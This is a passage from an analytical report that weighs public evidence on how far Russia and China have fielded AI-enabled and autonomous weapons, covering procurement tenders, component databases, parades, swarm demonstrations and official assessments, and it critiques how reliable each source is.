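Part of the difference comes from how ISW and CSIS define AI. ISW classes narrow, trained tasks such as terrain navigation and target locking as machine learning, and reserves "AI" mostly for work that needs something like human judgement, such as choosing a target. It says that a drone with machine vision is not yet fully AI-enabled. CSIS calls the same functions AI. A Molniya that homes in on a howitzer an operator has marked would count as AI for CSIS and as machine learning for ISW.

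Terminology is only part of the explanation, because ISW's conclusion about scale also covered machine learning. The number of launches probably grew over the summer of 2025. ISW may also have overlooked the Molniya's homing system, which its assessment does not discuss even though the drone had been at the front for a year by then.

Neither institute defines "at scale". ISW already knew of what was evidently the V2U and of the estimate of 30 to 50 launches a day, but it classed the launches as tests. If the estimate was right, Russia was launching more V2Us in a month than the number of Lancets CSIS reports for September, so a weapon that one analyst considers to be in testing can be launched more often than an established one.

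ISW and CSIS still disagreed about target selection in April 2026, having read the same thin evidence differently. ISW's Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that the automatic decision-making component was "still missing". An AI developer in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign "Walrus", said that both armies already had the capability but did not use it widely, which could reconcile the two views. He expected more adoption within 18 months. The Zaporizhzhia modules, which came to light that summer, support CSIS on whether Russia has such weapons, but not on how common they are.

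CSIS drew on Russian policy documents, media reports and officials' statements, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. It also consulted foreign experts on the Russian armed forces. The channels include closed and semi-closed groups where engineers discuss shortages and technical problems, though drone builders also have an interest in praising their products. Policy documents show intentions, and Russia keeps the most relevant one, its ten-year armament programme, secret. The interviews with Ukrainians were the most useful for testing manufacturers' claims, including the Lancet's advertised strike on a naval drone and Kronshtadt's swarms.

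### Where the components come from

CSIS also analysed HUR's public database of foreign components from Russian weapons, which held more than 5,350 components in January 2026. CSIS counted 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors that came from drones and could support onboard AI, or 705 parts in all. Companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of these parts, including about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory units and 38 per cent of the sensors. Swiss companies made over a fifth of the processors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the 705 parts.

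These shares show who makes the foreign parts, not who sells them to Russia. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, The Insider reports. The database lists only foreign parts, so the shares also exclude parts made in Russia.

The total of 705 does not measure autonomy, because CSIS included every processor that could in theory support AI, along with sensors such as gyroscopes and accelerometers, which a drone needs just to fly steadily. The Nvidia modules are better evidence of capability. CSIS lists them in a Shahed-136, a V2U and a ZALA 421-16E, and in August 2026 HUR reported one in a new cruise missile, the S-71M. That module was marked as made in March 2025, so Russia was still obtaining these computers three years into the full-scale war. HUR has also counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in a new Geran-5,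 according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*, though most such counts are weak evidence about AI until someone sorts the parts by function.

### Production targets and actual launches

A draft Russian strategy for unmanned aviation aims for about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, counting civilian and military aircraft together. These targets do not show how many drones Russia makes now or how many of those carry AI. Russia launched 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, a rate of about 26,000 a year for that model alone.

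Launches are better evidence of output because they record weapons that Russia had already built. VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran tự nhận diện* gives Ukrainian figures showing that launches of jet-powered drones rose from several hundred in June 2026 to nearly 3,000 in August. The article treats this increase as a sign that Russia makes thousands a month, but an army can save drones for months and then use them quickly, so some of the rise may have come from stock.

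Lee expects Russia to make more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI into them. One sign that production is becoming easier to expand is HUR's finding that the newest Geran-4 uses an engine made at Alabuga in Russia instead of the earlier Chinese one. The launch figures for June to August do not separate drones with cameras from those without, and they predate the autumn version with the Susanin system.

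## Procurement documents: what the Chinese military is trying to buy

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so there are no combat launches to count. The most detailed public evidence about its plans for military AI comes from the tender notices that PLA units publish.

### Intelligentization

"Intelligentization" is the PLA's term for modernizing its forces through AI and related technology. In 2020 Xi Jinping listed it as the third step in the PLA's modernization, after mechanization and informatization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, describes how the steps build on one another. Mechanization supplies modern weapons in quantity, informatization connects them and collects their data, and intelligentization uses AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. According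 to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), the Chinese National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy 2020* made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) calls the definitions purposefully vague and notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for this kind of warfare.

The doctrine explains much of what the PLA wants to buy. Under "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command systems instead of wearing down its whole army. Under "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find the weak points to strike. Both ideas depend on finding targets and making decisions quickly. Chinese leaders also doubt that their officers make good enough decisions, which gives them another reason to want software that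 recommends what to do.

### How CSET selected 9,000 documents

The main study of these notices is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The study searched PLA procurement documents published between January 2023 and December 2024 for AI-related keywords and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to identify those that concerned AI, which came to more than 9,000. The same model translated these into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

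CSET defined "AI-related" broadly, counting any document whose purchase might involve an AI system, hardware that could run one, or the collection and labelling of data. The 9,000 documents include requests for facial-recognition cameras at barracks gates, and one unit wanted more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and about 130 pairs of translation glasses for a security system. CSET also uses "request for proposal" for several kinds of notice, from open tenders to announcements that a unit intends to buy something later. A single project could produce both, so there may be fewer than 9,000 projects.

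Probasco and colleagues describe only where requests seemed to cluster, not what share concerned each function, because many requests gave too little detail or covered several tasks at once. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, found that about 1.9 per cent of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 related to AI or autonomy. The two studies' figures cannot show a trend, because one counts contracts and the other counts requests.

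### Decision support and targeting

The PLA asked for AI decision-support systems for several levels of command. For strategic decisions, units wanted software that would gather news, social media posts and business data, display events on a map and predict unrest or political tension. At least one request was for help planning responses to "major international and domestic events". For commanders closer to the fighting, units wanted software that would link intelligence reports to a target's location, and a "collaborative tactical cloud" for sharing reconnaissance and fire support.

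American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests that CSET found cover the first three steps, and a few cover damage assessment. If the target were a howitzer at the edge of a wood, software for the first three steps might combine satellite radar images with drone video, distinguish the gun from the trees, and follow it when it moved. An officer could then decide whether to fire. One request was for better ways to recognize people hidden by camouflage.

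These are decision-support systems, not LAWS, because a person would still pick the target. But CSET's account does not cover how much time an officer would have to check a recommendation, or what else the officer would see.

A few requests relate more directly to weapons. Units sought technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, and AI-supported data processing to improve torpedo homing.

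### Ships, submarines and satellites

Requests about the sea were especially common. Some were for detection tools, including software to recognize submarines from sonar data, form three-dimensional images of small underwater objects and combine data from many sensors to follow ships. Others were for measurements of the ocean, such as its background noise, salinity and temperature at different depths. These matter for detection because sound travels differently through warm and cold water, and a navy must know the normal background noise to notice a submarine.

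Probasco and colleagues interpret this as an effort to counter American submarines, which are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. They acknowledge that the same data would be useful for fishing, research and safe navigation, but assume a military or security purpose because the PLA is the buyer. That assumption is reasonable for a sonar classifier but weak for a fog forecast, which any navy needs to navigate safely.

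The evidence on space is less certain. Units asked for algorithms to determine satellites' orbits and orientation and to detect orbit changes. These requests were short, and CSET could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target", *mubiao*, can also mean any object that a sensor is observing. CSET included the requests it was unsure about.

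### Control of many aircraft at once

One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances greater than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). Kronshtadt's Grom, by comparison, was supposed to direct up to ten.

CSET's one-sentence description does not specify what the aircraft are or whether they would work as a swarm. One control centre could direct 80 drones along separate routes without the drones communicating with each other. The system would also depend on long-distance radio or satellite links, which an enemy would try to jam. The Chinese drones could therefore be less autonomous than a few Russian V2Us with no modem.

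Other requests suggest that the PLA wants more than remote control. Units sought networks for passing data within mixed groups of unmanned vehicles. One request was for a system that would support deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, in simulations of how people or software agents assign tasks. According to Probasco and colleagues, command systems of this kind could quickly pass information from the aircraft that finds a target to the one that attacks it.

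The study leaves out most requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles because it deals with command, sensing and communications. Probasco and colleagues promised to analyse those requests later, and CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes the study as the first in a series on what the PLA wants to buy. No robotics paper, which would bear most directly on LAWS, appears to have followed by early December 2026. The three researchers did mention unmanned combat vehicles and drone swarms in a *Foreign Affairs* article, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. For now, the drones and vehicles that China has displayed publicly provide some of the missing evidence.

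### Short deadlines and small budgets

Many of the requests required delivery within three to six months of signing a contract, and most involved fairly small sums. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA was often running trials. Designing and testing a new missile takes years, but in six months a company can adapt existing software, install it and show it to a unit. If the software doesn't work, the unit has lost little money and can ask another company. The small budgets suggest that the PLA doesn't expect every project to succeed.

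This is probably right for a target-recognition program or a swarm network. It is less convincing for security cameras and data storage, which companies sell ready-made and could deliver to any customer in three months. A short deadline can therefore indicate either an experiment or a ready-made purchase, and without a breakdown by function nobody can tell how many of the 9,000 documents concern experiments.

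Many of the PLA's requests, though not all, required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which kept the PLA from experimenting with newer companies. As evidence of exceptions, CSET cites requests for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. That example is weak because DeepSeek publishes its models openly, so an older company could install one for the PLA without DeepSeek bidding.

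### Requests for Chinese language models

Two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, updated the findings in April 2026. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes military requests for language models developed by DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack".

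The command system for unmanned vehicles is the most relevant request here. A language model in that system might turn an officer's written order into separate tasks for each vehicle, or summarize the vehicles' reports. It would not need to recognize targets such as howitzers, as the vision software on a V2U does. The short description that McFaul and Bresnick quote leaves open whether the vehicles carry weapons and who would approve an attack.

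The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also reports that dozens of PLA procurement documents called for tools based on DeepSeek models over about six months in 2025, and that a number of defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools. Those contracts are evidence of purchase, unlike most of the CSET material. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives cited procurement records showing that the PLA had sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a short rewrite of an agency story. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited the AI company Zhipu several times, but the article gives no details of what they discussed.

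McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" these models, but near the end they say that procurement documents don't allow comprehensive claims about adoption. The second statement is safer because their examples are requests. They also argue for tighter American controls on chip exports, and the House committees want to keep Chinese models out of US federal contracts. These aims don't make the documents false, but they give both groups a reason to treat a request as a finished system.

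### What public tenders leave out

CSET's data contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no request for a major weapon system. The PLA presumably buys new missiles, warships and combat drones through channels that outsiders cannot see. A lack of public records on autonomous weapons therefore would not show that a country has none. The PLA publishes procurement notices partly to reach companies that have not worked for it before, so the sample leans towards software and commercial equipment. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that these newer suppliers matter, but that state-owned companies still lead in AI-related defence procurement.

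Outsiders cannot easily check the study. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues quote from them without citing individual ones, partly because they consider the material sensitive. That reason is understandable, but a reader who wonders whether "airborne assets" means drones or crewed aircraft cannot look up the source and can only ask the researchers, who invite questions.

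In a separate study for the data company WireScreen, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and military academies sought particular chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for two Nvidia chips under US export controls. This supports CSET's finding that the PLA openly seeks advanced AI hardware, but it does not confirm any of the requests about targeting or aircraft control.

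Probasco and colleagues also say that they cannot tell from the documents whether the proposals led to workable products that the PLA adopted, and that they have no information on how well any system performed. Nearly all of their evidence therefore falls between concept and purchase on the six-stage scale.

### Obstacles described by Chinese experts

Chinese specialists have written about the barriers to military AI. For his 2024 study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed those barriers. Specialists at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, and specialists in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the specialists thought that the United States was ahead.

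Several of the problems they named reappear in the tender notices as things that the PLA wanted companies to solve.

| Obstacle in the articles of 2020–2022 | What PLA units requested in 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|
| Little combat data, and some military records only on paper | Systems for collecting, storing and managing data |
| Sensors that lag behind the best foreign ones, particularly under water | AI to strengthen weak signals and recognize sonar contacts |
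| Links to drones that an enemy can jam, and swarms that need constant data exchange | Networks for mixed swarms and algorithms to resist jamming |
| Weapons and sensors that cannot easily share data | Software to combine data from different sensors |

The match suggests that many of the requests reflect gaps in what the PLA can do, not strengths.

The lack of combat data is the hardest problem to solve through procurement. The specialists worried that exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a model trained on exercise data might fail in war. They proposed simulations, methods that learn from small samples, and partnerships with commercial data companies. The war in Ukraine is another source of lessons. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) calls it a military laboratory for China and traces how the PLA turns its observations into training, purchases and hardware.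 But observing a foreign war supplies ideas more readily than labelled training data, such as pictures of camouflaged howitzers.

CSET's account describes no requests that are clearly about testing, although CSET set aside those about engineering and training. The specialists said that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that China lacked standards for evaluating such weapons. Some also wrote that AI could not tell combatants from civilians. Delegates in Geneva raised similar concerns about reliability and predictability, which makes it harder to argue that only opponents of these weapons hold them.

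These articles are imperfect evidence. Authors outside the PLA may not know about secret projects, and those inside may not be free to mention them. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. This inference is sensible but can overstate a gap, since people also recommend improving things that already work. The articles also predate the requests for DeepSeek, so their descriptions of what AI can do are out of date.

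In the newer RAND study, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They found that writers still worried about scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI. The study found little discussion of escalation or of AI systems escaping human control, both of which the writers Bresnick studied had discussed at length.

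The difference between the two studies is weak evidence that opinion in the PLA has changed. Chinese experts may have become less worried, but the studies also used different criteria to choose articles. Bresnick's search terms paired "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find writers concerned about escalation. Wang and colleagues concentrated on how the PLA wants to use AI in combat and logistics.

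### From requests to working systems

Outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through the People's Liberation Army (PLA) because they lack systematic and reliable information, according to Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Her chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US research institute, *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), identifies unmanned systems as a current use. PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command as the next step, but a distant one.

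Nouwens suggests using civilian progress as a proxy for the PLA's, since the PLA would probably be closer to military decision-making software if Chinese companies had built successful civilian versions. This is a useful rough guide, but it could easily make the PLA look more advanced than it is. A delivery company, for example, has millions of past deliveries to learn from and no enemy feeding it false data.

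Politics may affect demand for these systems as much as technology does. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, have cited Ukraine's Delta system and argued that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts quoted in the article doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. A party that distrusts its officers could try to gain speed through software instead. Nouwens similarly suggests that leaders facing continued corruption among senior officers might seek AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal commanders.

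Purges have reached two former heads of the PLA's equipment department, which buys its weapons. Li Shangfu, who ran the department from 2017 to 2022, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him for bribery the following June. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's highest-ranking general, who had run the department before Li. Such purges could delay deliveries if officials become afraid to sign contracts, or improve them if suppliers stop cheating. The thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 show at least that units kept looking for AI suppliers during the first wave of purges.

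Some small suppliers also cheat. In February 2026 the PLA barred Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company with 266 employees, from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes such violations as common in PLA procurement. A bidder that misstates its qualifications may also overstate what its software can do, and a unit with a three-month contract has little time to check.

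## Parades, tests and official assessments: what China has shown it can deploy

Tender notices seldom describe complete weapons, so outsiders learn about China's uncrewed aircraft, robots and underwater vehicles largely from what Chinese officials and arms makers choose to show at parades, at the Zhuhai air show and on state television. These displays show that a machine exists, but outsiders can seldom tell from them how much of an attack its software can carry out.

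### Machines on parade and at Zhuhai

On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded through Beijing to mark eighty years since the end of the Second World War. The columns included uncrewed combat aircraft, armed ground vehicles, four-legged "robot wolves" and two large uncrewed underwater vehicles, the AJX002 and the HSU100. Organizers had said beforehand that all the equipment was in active service, which would put it at the fielding stage. On the six-stage scale the parade counts only as a demonstration, because trucks carried most of the uncrewed systems past the stands and outsiders could not check which units, if any, had them.

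Even basic specifications can take months to appear. At the parade, the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed the Hurricane 3000, a truck that disables drones with microwaves. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) report in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter, that the company released some of the truck's specifications the following January. Norinco claims a range of three kilometres against small drones.

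The GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, appeared at the 2019 parade and again in 2025. In November 2025 the air force released a video of one flying beside a crewed J-20 fighter, though little is known about the type, according to FlightGlobal. The video suggests that the air force wants the GJ-11 to accompany fighters, but it does not show whether the drone's own software or a pilot on the ground kept it in formation.

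At Zhuhai in November 2024, the state aircraft maker AVIC presented a jet drone called Nine Sky (Jiu Tian) and a platform called Jetank that would release dozens of small drones from a "hive" module. The trade site DroneXL instead credits the Jiu Tian with carrying more than 100 small drones, so reports differ on which aircraft carries the swarm. The Jiu Tian did not fly until December 2025, a year after the show. The aircraft's design does not show whether the small drones would coordinate after release.

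In December 2024 China launched its first Type 076, an amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult, which is a more serious commitment than showing a model at an air show. The US Department of Defense expects the ship to carry drones, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The same report mentions a drone called the Feyi. Chinese researchers said in early 2025 that it could leave a submarine, fly, return to it and cross repeatedly between sea and air, but their claim is the only evidence for this.

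Underwater vehicles are the one case where considerable autonomy is plausible even without relying on anyone's claims. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a vehicle the size of the AJX002 must navigate by itself for long stretches to be useful. But following a stored route is much easier than deciding which ship to attack.

A ground robot that moves well may not be able to aim a weapon by itself. Four-legged robots need sophisticated software to keep their balance on rough ground, but that software does not aim weapons. During a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. A soldier operated the robot by remote control. The robot wolves in the Beijing parade may be able to do more, but the parade did not demonstrate it.

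### One soldier and 200 drones

The most widely reported Chinese claim about autonomy dates from 20 January 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV aired a report on drone tests by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. CCTV said one person could control a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) gives a detailed account, based on the South China Morning Post's coverage.

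According to the broadcast, the drones divided the work among themselves, which would make them a swarm in the strict sense. Some scouted, some jammed or acted as decoys, and others attacked, and a drone could switch roles. Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at the university, called this "autonomous negotiation". He also said that drones under jamming could plan their own flight paths and go on searching an area together. The researchers had trained the software in simulators and in real flights.

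This does not show that the swarm was a LAWS. If an operator sent it to a wood that might hide howitzers, software could make the tactical decision to assign ten drones to scout and five to attack, while a person still marked the howitzer for the five to hit. Neither Rediff nor Morris and colleagues report whether a person or the drones picked the targets, which is the most important omission.

CCTV claimed that one person "can" control more than 200 drones, and Rediff describes footage of more than one researcher watching the status of multiple drones on a screen. This is weaker evidence than a record of one soldier commanding 200 aircraft in a single flight. The published accounts omit the number of drones that flew, the location, the share that completed the mission and the strength of the jamming. A drone that copes with one weak jammer on a test range may still fail against the mixture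 of signals over the Ukrainian front.

DroneXL (2026), the most useful sceptical account, points out that "control" on this scale usually means that the operator sets objectives and monitors a screen while algorithms handle the routes and prevent collisions. If the automation failed in flight, nobody could steer 200 aircraft by hand. DroneXL also thought that the test had "almost certainly" taken place in clear weather over terrain mapped in advance. This is a sensible guess, but DroneXL had no data from the test and relied on the same broadcast as everyone else.

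Independent analysts had no drone to take apart and no flight records to check, and the foreign coverage all goes back to one state broadcast about a state university. The evidence supports describing the drone as a prototype. More prototypes will probably follow, since DroneXL reports that over 200 teams from 106 universities competed in 2025 in drone scenarios organized by a branch of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA.

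### Atlas and other swarms

The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) has something closer to a finished product. Its Atlas system, which debuted at Zhuhai in 2024, consists of launch, command and support vehicles. Each launch vehicle holds 48 drones, and one command vehicle can control up to 96, according to EurAsian Times (2026). On 25 March 2026, state media showed the first demonstration of the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike. The limit of 96 is less than half the university's figure, perhaps because CETC must deliver the capability it advertises.

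*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes a CCTV video, apparently about the same system, in which CETC engineers claimed that the drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal" and that they "operate entirely on their own without human controls". The first claim is believable, since a drone without a signal can carry on with a task that a person has set, much as a Lancet follows a target that its crew has marked. The second claim would include choosing what to hit, and an edited demonstration by the manufacturer can't establish that.

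Hosford finds CETC's claims somewhat more credible because China's civilian sector has also announced breakthroughs in swarming. This is weak support, because companies that want the same contracts as CETC also have reason to exaggerate, and none of the civilian claims he mentions comes with a test that outsiders could repeat.

Other claims involve no hardware. In May 2026 a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University published a method for drones to keep hunting after an enemy has jammed their radios and blinded their cameras. The team reported a 100 per cent kill rate, but DroneXL (2026) pointed out that this was only in simulation. A simulation includes only the countermeasures its programmers thought of. By the standard applied to Kronshtadt's swarms, the method is a concept.

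### Exercises around Taiwan

Exercises are better evidence of fielding than parades because ordinary units take part. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025), written on 29 December 2025, reports that the PLA began a large exercise around Taiwan that day, "Justice Mission 2025", with live fire planned for the next. The exercise simulated a blockade of the island's main ports. Taiwan's defence ministry counted nearly 90 military aircraft and about 30 ships on the first day, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). Those totals are good evidence of scale but do not show how many of the aircraft were uncrewed or what their software could do.

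PLA drones operate near Taiwan's outlying islands. The Department of Defense reports that drones dropped leaflets on Kinmen during the 2024 exercises, and in January 2026 Taiwan said a reconnaissance drone had briefly entered the airspace of Pratas. A remote pilot or a preprogrammed route would be enough for either task.

Changes in routine training matter more. According to Morris and colleagues, the PLA used to hold one-off drone warfare exercises but has now made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements. That is decent evidence that units have drones to train with. They also describe a navy drill, shown on CCTV on 4 January 2026, in which several attack drones flew at ships in waves at very low altitude. The drones played the enemy and the sailors had to shoot them down, so the drill is only indirect evidence that the navy is preparing to launch swarms itself.

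### Exports and the word "autonomous"

China has sold its Caihong and Wing Loong drones to ten countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Pakistan and Serbia, according to the Department of Defense. Customers have used them in wars, including Libya's, so there is outside evidence that the aircraft and their missiles work. But crews fly these drones remotely, so their combat record is not evidence of how an autonomous swarm would perform.

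Makers of smaller drones advertise more autonomy. Ziyan, a Chinese company, marketed its Blowfish A2, a small armed helicopter drone, as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously, and reportedly sold it to the United Arab Emirates. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including in lethal strikes. His warning relied on the advertising, and confirming that the drones can do this would require test results from a buyer or a documented attack in which nobody had chosen the target.

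In a newer example from Hosford, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a small company, offers a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits a ten-inch quadcopter built for strikes. The phrase does not make clear whether a soldier must still approve the attack. Hosford suspects the company is seeking PLA contracts, since the civilian market for such a module must be tiny.

A Norinco video at the company's Zhuhai stand in 2024 showed drones supplying data for tracking targets and planning strikes, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*. Almost everything was automatic except the order to fire, which Norinco says a person still gives. The PLA had used the system in an exercise. It combines drones with the kind of decision-support software that PLA units request in their tenders.

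The company's uncrewed systems also featured in a "border control" demonstration in July 2025, which the South China Morning Post covered in *China showcases full spectrum of drone technology in 'border control' exercise*. The demonstration had six phases, from reconnaissance and AI planning to attack. The organizers scripted these phases and knew in advance what each machine would have to do, so the event was as much a sales presentation as a test.

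| System | Where China showed it | What its backers claim | Stage that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 combat drone | Parades in 2019 and 2025; air force video, 2025 | Active service; flight with fighters | Demonstration, possibly fielding |
| Jiu Tian | Zhuhai, 2024 | Release of a drone swarm | Demonstration of the aircraft only |
| AJX002 and HSU100 underwater vehicles | Parade, 2025 | Active service | Demonstration |
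| Robot wolves | Parade, 2025 | Active service | Demonstration |
| Defense university's swarm | State television, January 2026 | Drones divide tasks and keep searching under jamming | Prototype |
| Atlas swarm | Zhuhai, 2024; state television, March 2026 | Drones finish missions without a signal or human control | Demonstration |
| Norinco's strike system | Zhuhai, 2024; PLA exercise | Everything automatic except the order to fire | Demonstration |

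### What official assessments say, and who benefits

In its latest annual report on China, published on 23 December 2025, the Department of Defense assessed several Chinese unmanned systems whose makers advertised AI for navigation and for coordination with other unmanned systems. It concluded that these "generally still require human operators" to program fixed targets in advance, fly the machines remotely or supply extensive input. It judged the AI features shown at Zhuhai to be either aspirations, such as advanced swarm manoeuvres, or modest abilities for narrow tasks.

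This is the most specific official assessment of Chinese autonomy, and it supports classifying most of the displayed systems as not yet fielded. However, it describes 2024, before the Beijing parade, the university's broadcast and the full Atlas demonstration. It deals with systems that China advertised, so it would not cover a secret weapon already in a unit's hands. The previous edition was less critical, noting that air and trade shows displayed "growing numbers of autonomous and teaming systems", FlightGlobal reported. Unlike the newer edition, that description relied on the systems' labels and did not assess what they could do.

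The department asks Congress for money to counter the PLA, so it has an interest in making Chinese weapons look formidable. A finding that Chinese autonomy is modest runs against that interest, so it deserves more trust than an alarming one. The department may also have a weaker incentive to understate Chinese capabilities, because the preface describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in many years.

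*A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2025), published in the state-run China Daily, criticizes the Pentagon's report for being inconsistent, relying on outdated information and lacking a table of contents. The report does have a table of contents, but the criticism of outdated information is fair for its coverage of AI.

Private groups that produce estimates also have interests. In December 2026 the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than America, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Congress was debating a $1.5 trillion military budget at the time. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that other researchers object to the way the consultancy converted Chinese prices, and Michael Swaine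 of the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, said that such figures exaggerate the threat.

Whoever is right, total spending on equipment is a poor guide to how much autonomy China has put into its weapons. China could spend billions of dollars more on ships and missiles without fielding any more AI-enabled weapons. CBS News also cites a 2020 CSET study that put the PLA's spending on AI at more than $1.6 billion a year, about one per cent of the consultancy's figure for all equipment. That percentage is rough because the two figures cover different years and use different methods.

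Research institutes work largely from the same public displays as the press. Morris and colleagues prudently treat the swarm broadcast as partly a signal the PLA wanted to send.

### What would establish that China has fielded such weapons

According to the Department of Defense, the PLA has never fought with its current equipment, so no enemy has captured an Atlas drone to examine. The lack of combat reports counted against Kronshtadt's swarms, but it doesn't show whether Chinese swarms work, because there would be no reports either way.

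Regular sightings with particular units would help most to show that China has fielded a system. In December 2024 observers saw a WZ-9, a large Chinese drone, operating occasionally from an air base in the South China Sea, and the department inferred that the type was "semi-operational". Analysts have much better evidence for crewed aircraft. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate by RUSI, a British defence institute, that the air force has more than 300 J-20 fighters in 13 regiment-sized units. A similar tally for the GJ-11 or the Atlas would establish fielding, even if nobody outside China knew what the software did.

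Serial production is easier to detect for large aircraft than for small ones. Jackie Deal, founder of the Long Term Strategy Group, points to satellite images of a Chengdu factory that grew between 2019 and 2024, probably to build the J-20 in quantity. Small drones don't need special factory buildings, and Russian volunteers built the first Molniyas in garages. For a swarm, a series of contracts followed by deliveries to ordinary brigades would be more convincing evidence than satellite images.

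Live-fire exercises could show whether the weapons work. To be useful, they would need to have a regular brigade fire at moving targets under strong jamming, more than once and without the manufacturer's engineers. Foreign forces could help by recording radio traffic near an exercise. If a group of drones searched an area and attacked without receiving signals from the ground, Taiwanese or Japanese receivers might detect the absence of signals, though a preset mission would look much the same.

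Governments may already hold more of this evidence than they publish. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on first-hand accounts by military operators and officials from the United States, Japan, Taiwan, India and elsewhere who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. Most of them did not want to be named.

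Even good documentation of a unit would not establish whether its drones select their own targets. A brigade could receive drones that attack only what a soldier has marked, and a later software update could let them choose targets themselves without changing how they look in a parade.

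## Which fielded weapons the proposed definitions cover, and which came first

No treaty defines LAWS, so whether a drone counts as one depends partly on the definition used. Four definitions matter here: the GGE's characterization of September 2026, the ICRC's definition, the one in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and China's, from working papers it submitted to the GGE in 2018 and 2022. The first three probably cover weapons that Russia has already used in Ukraine, while China's covers almost no existing weapons.

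### The GGE's characterization

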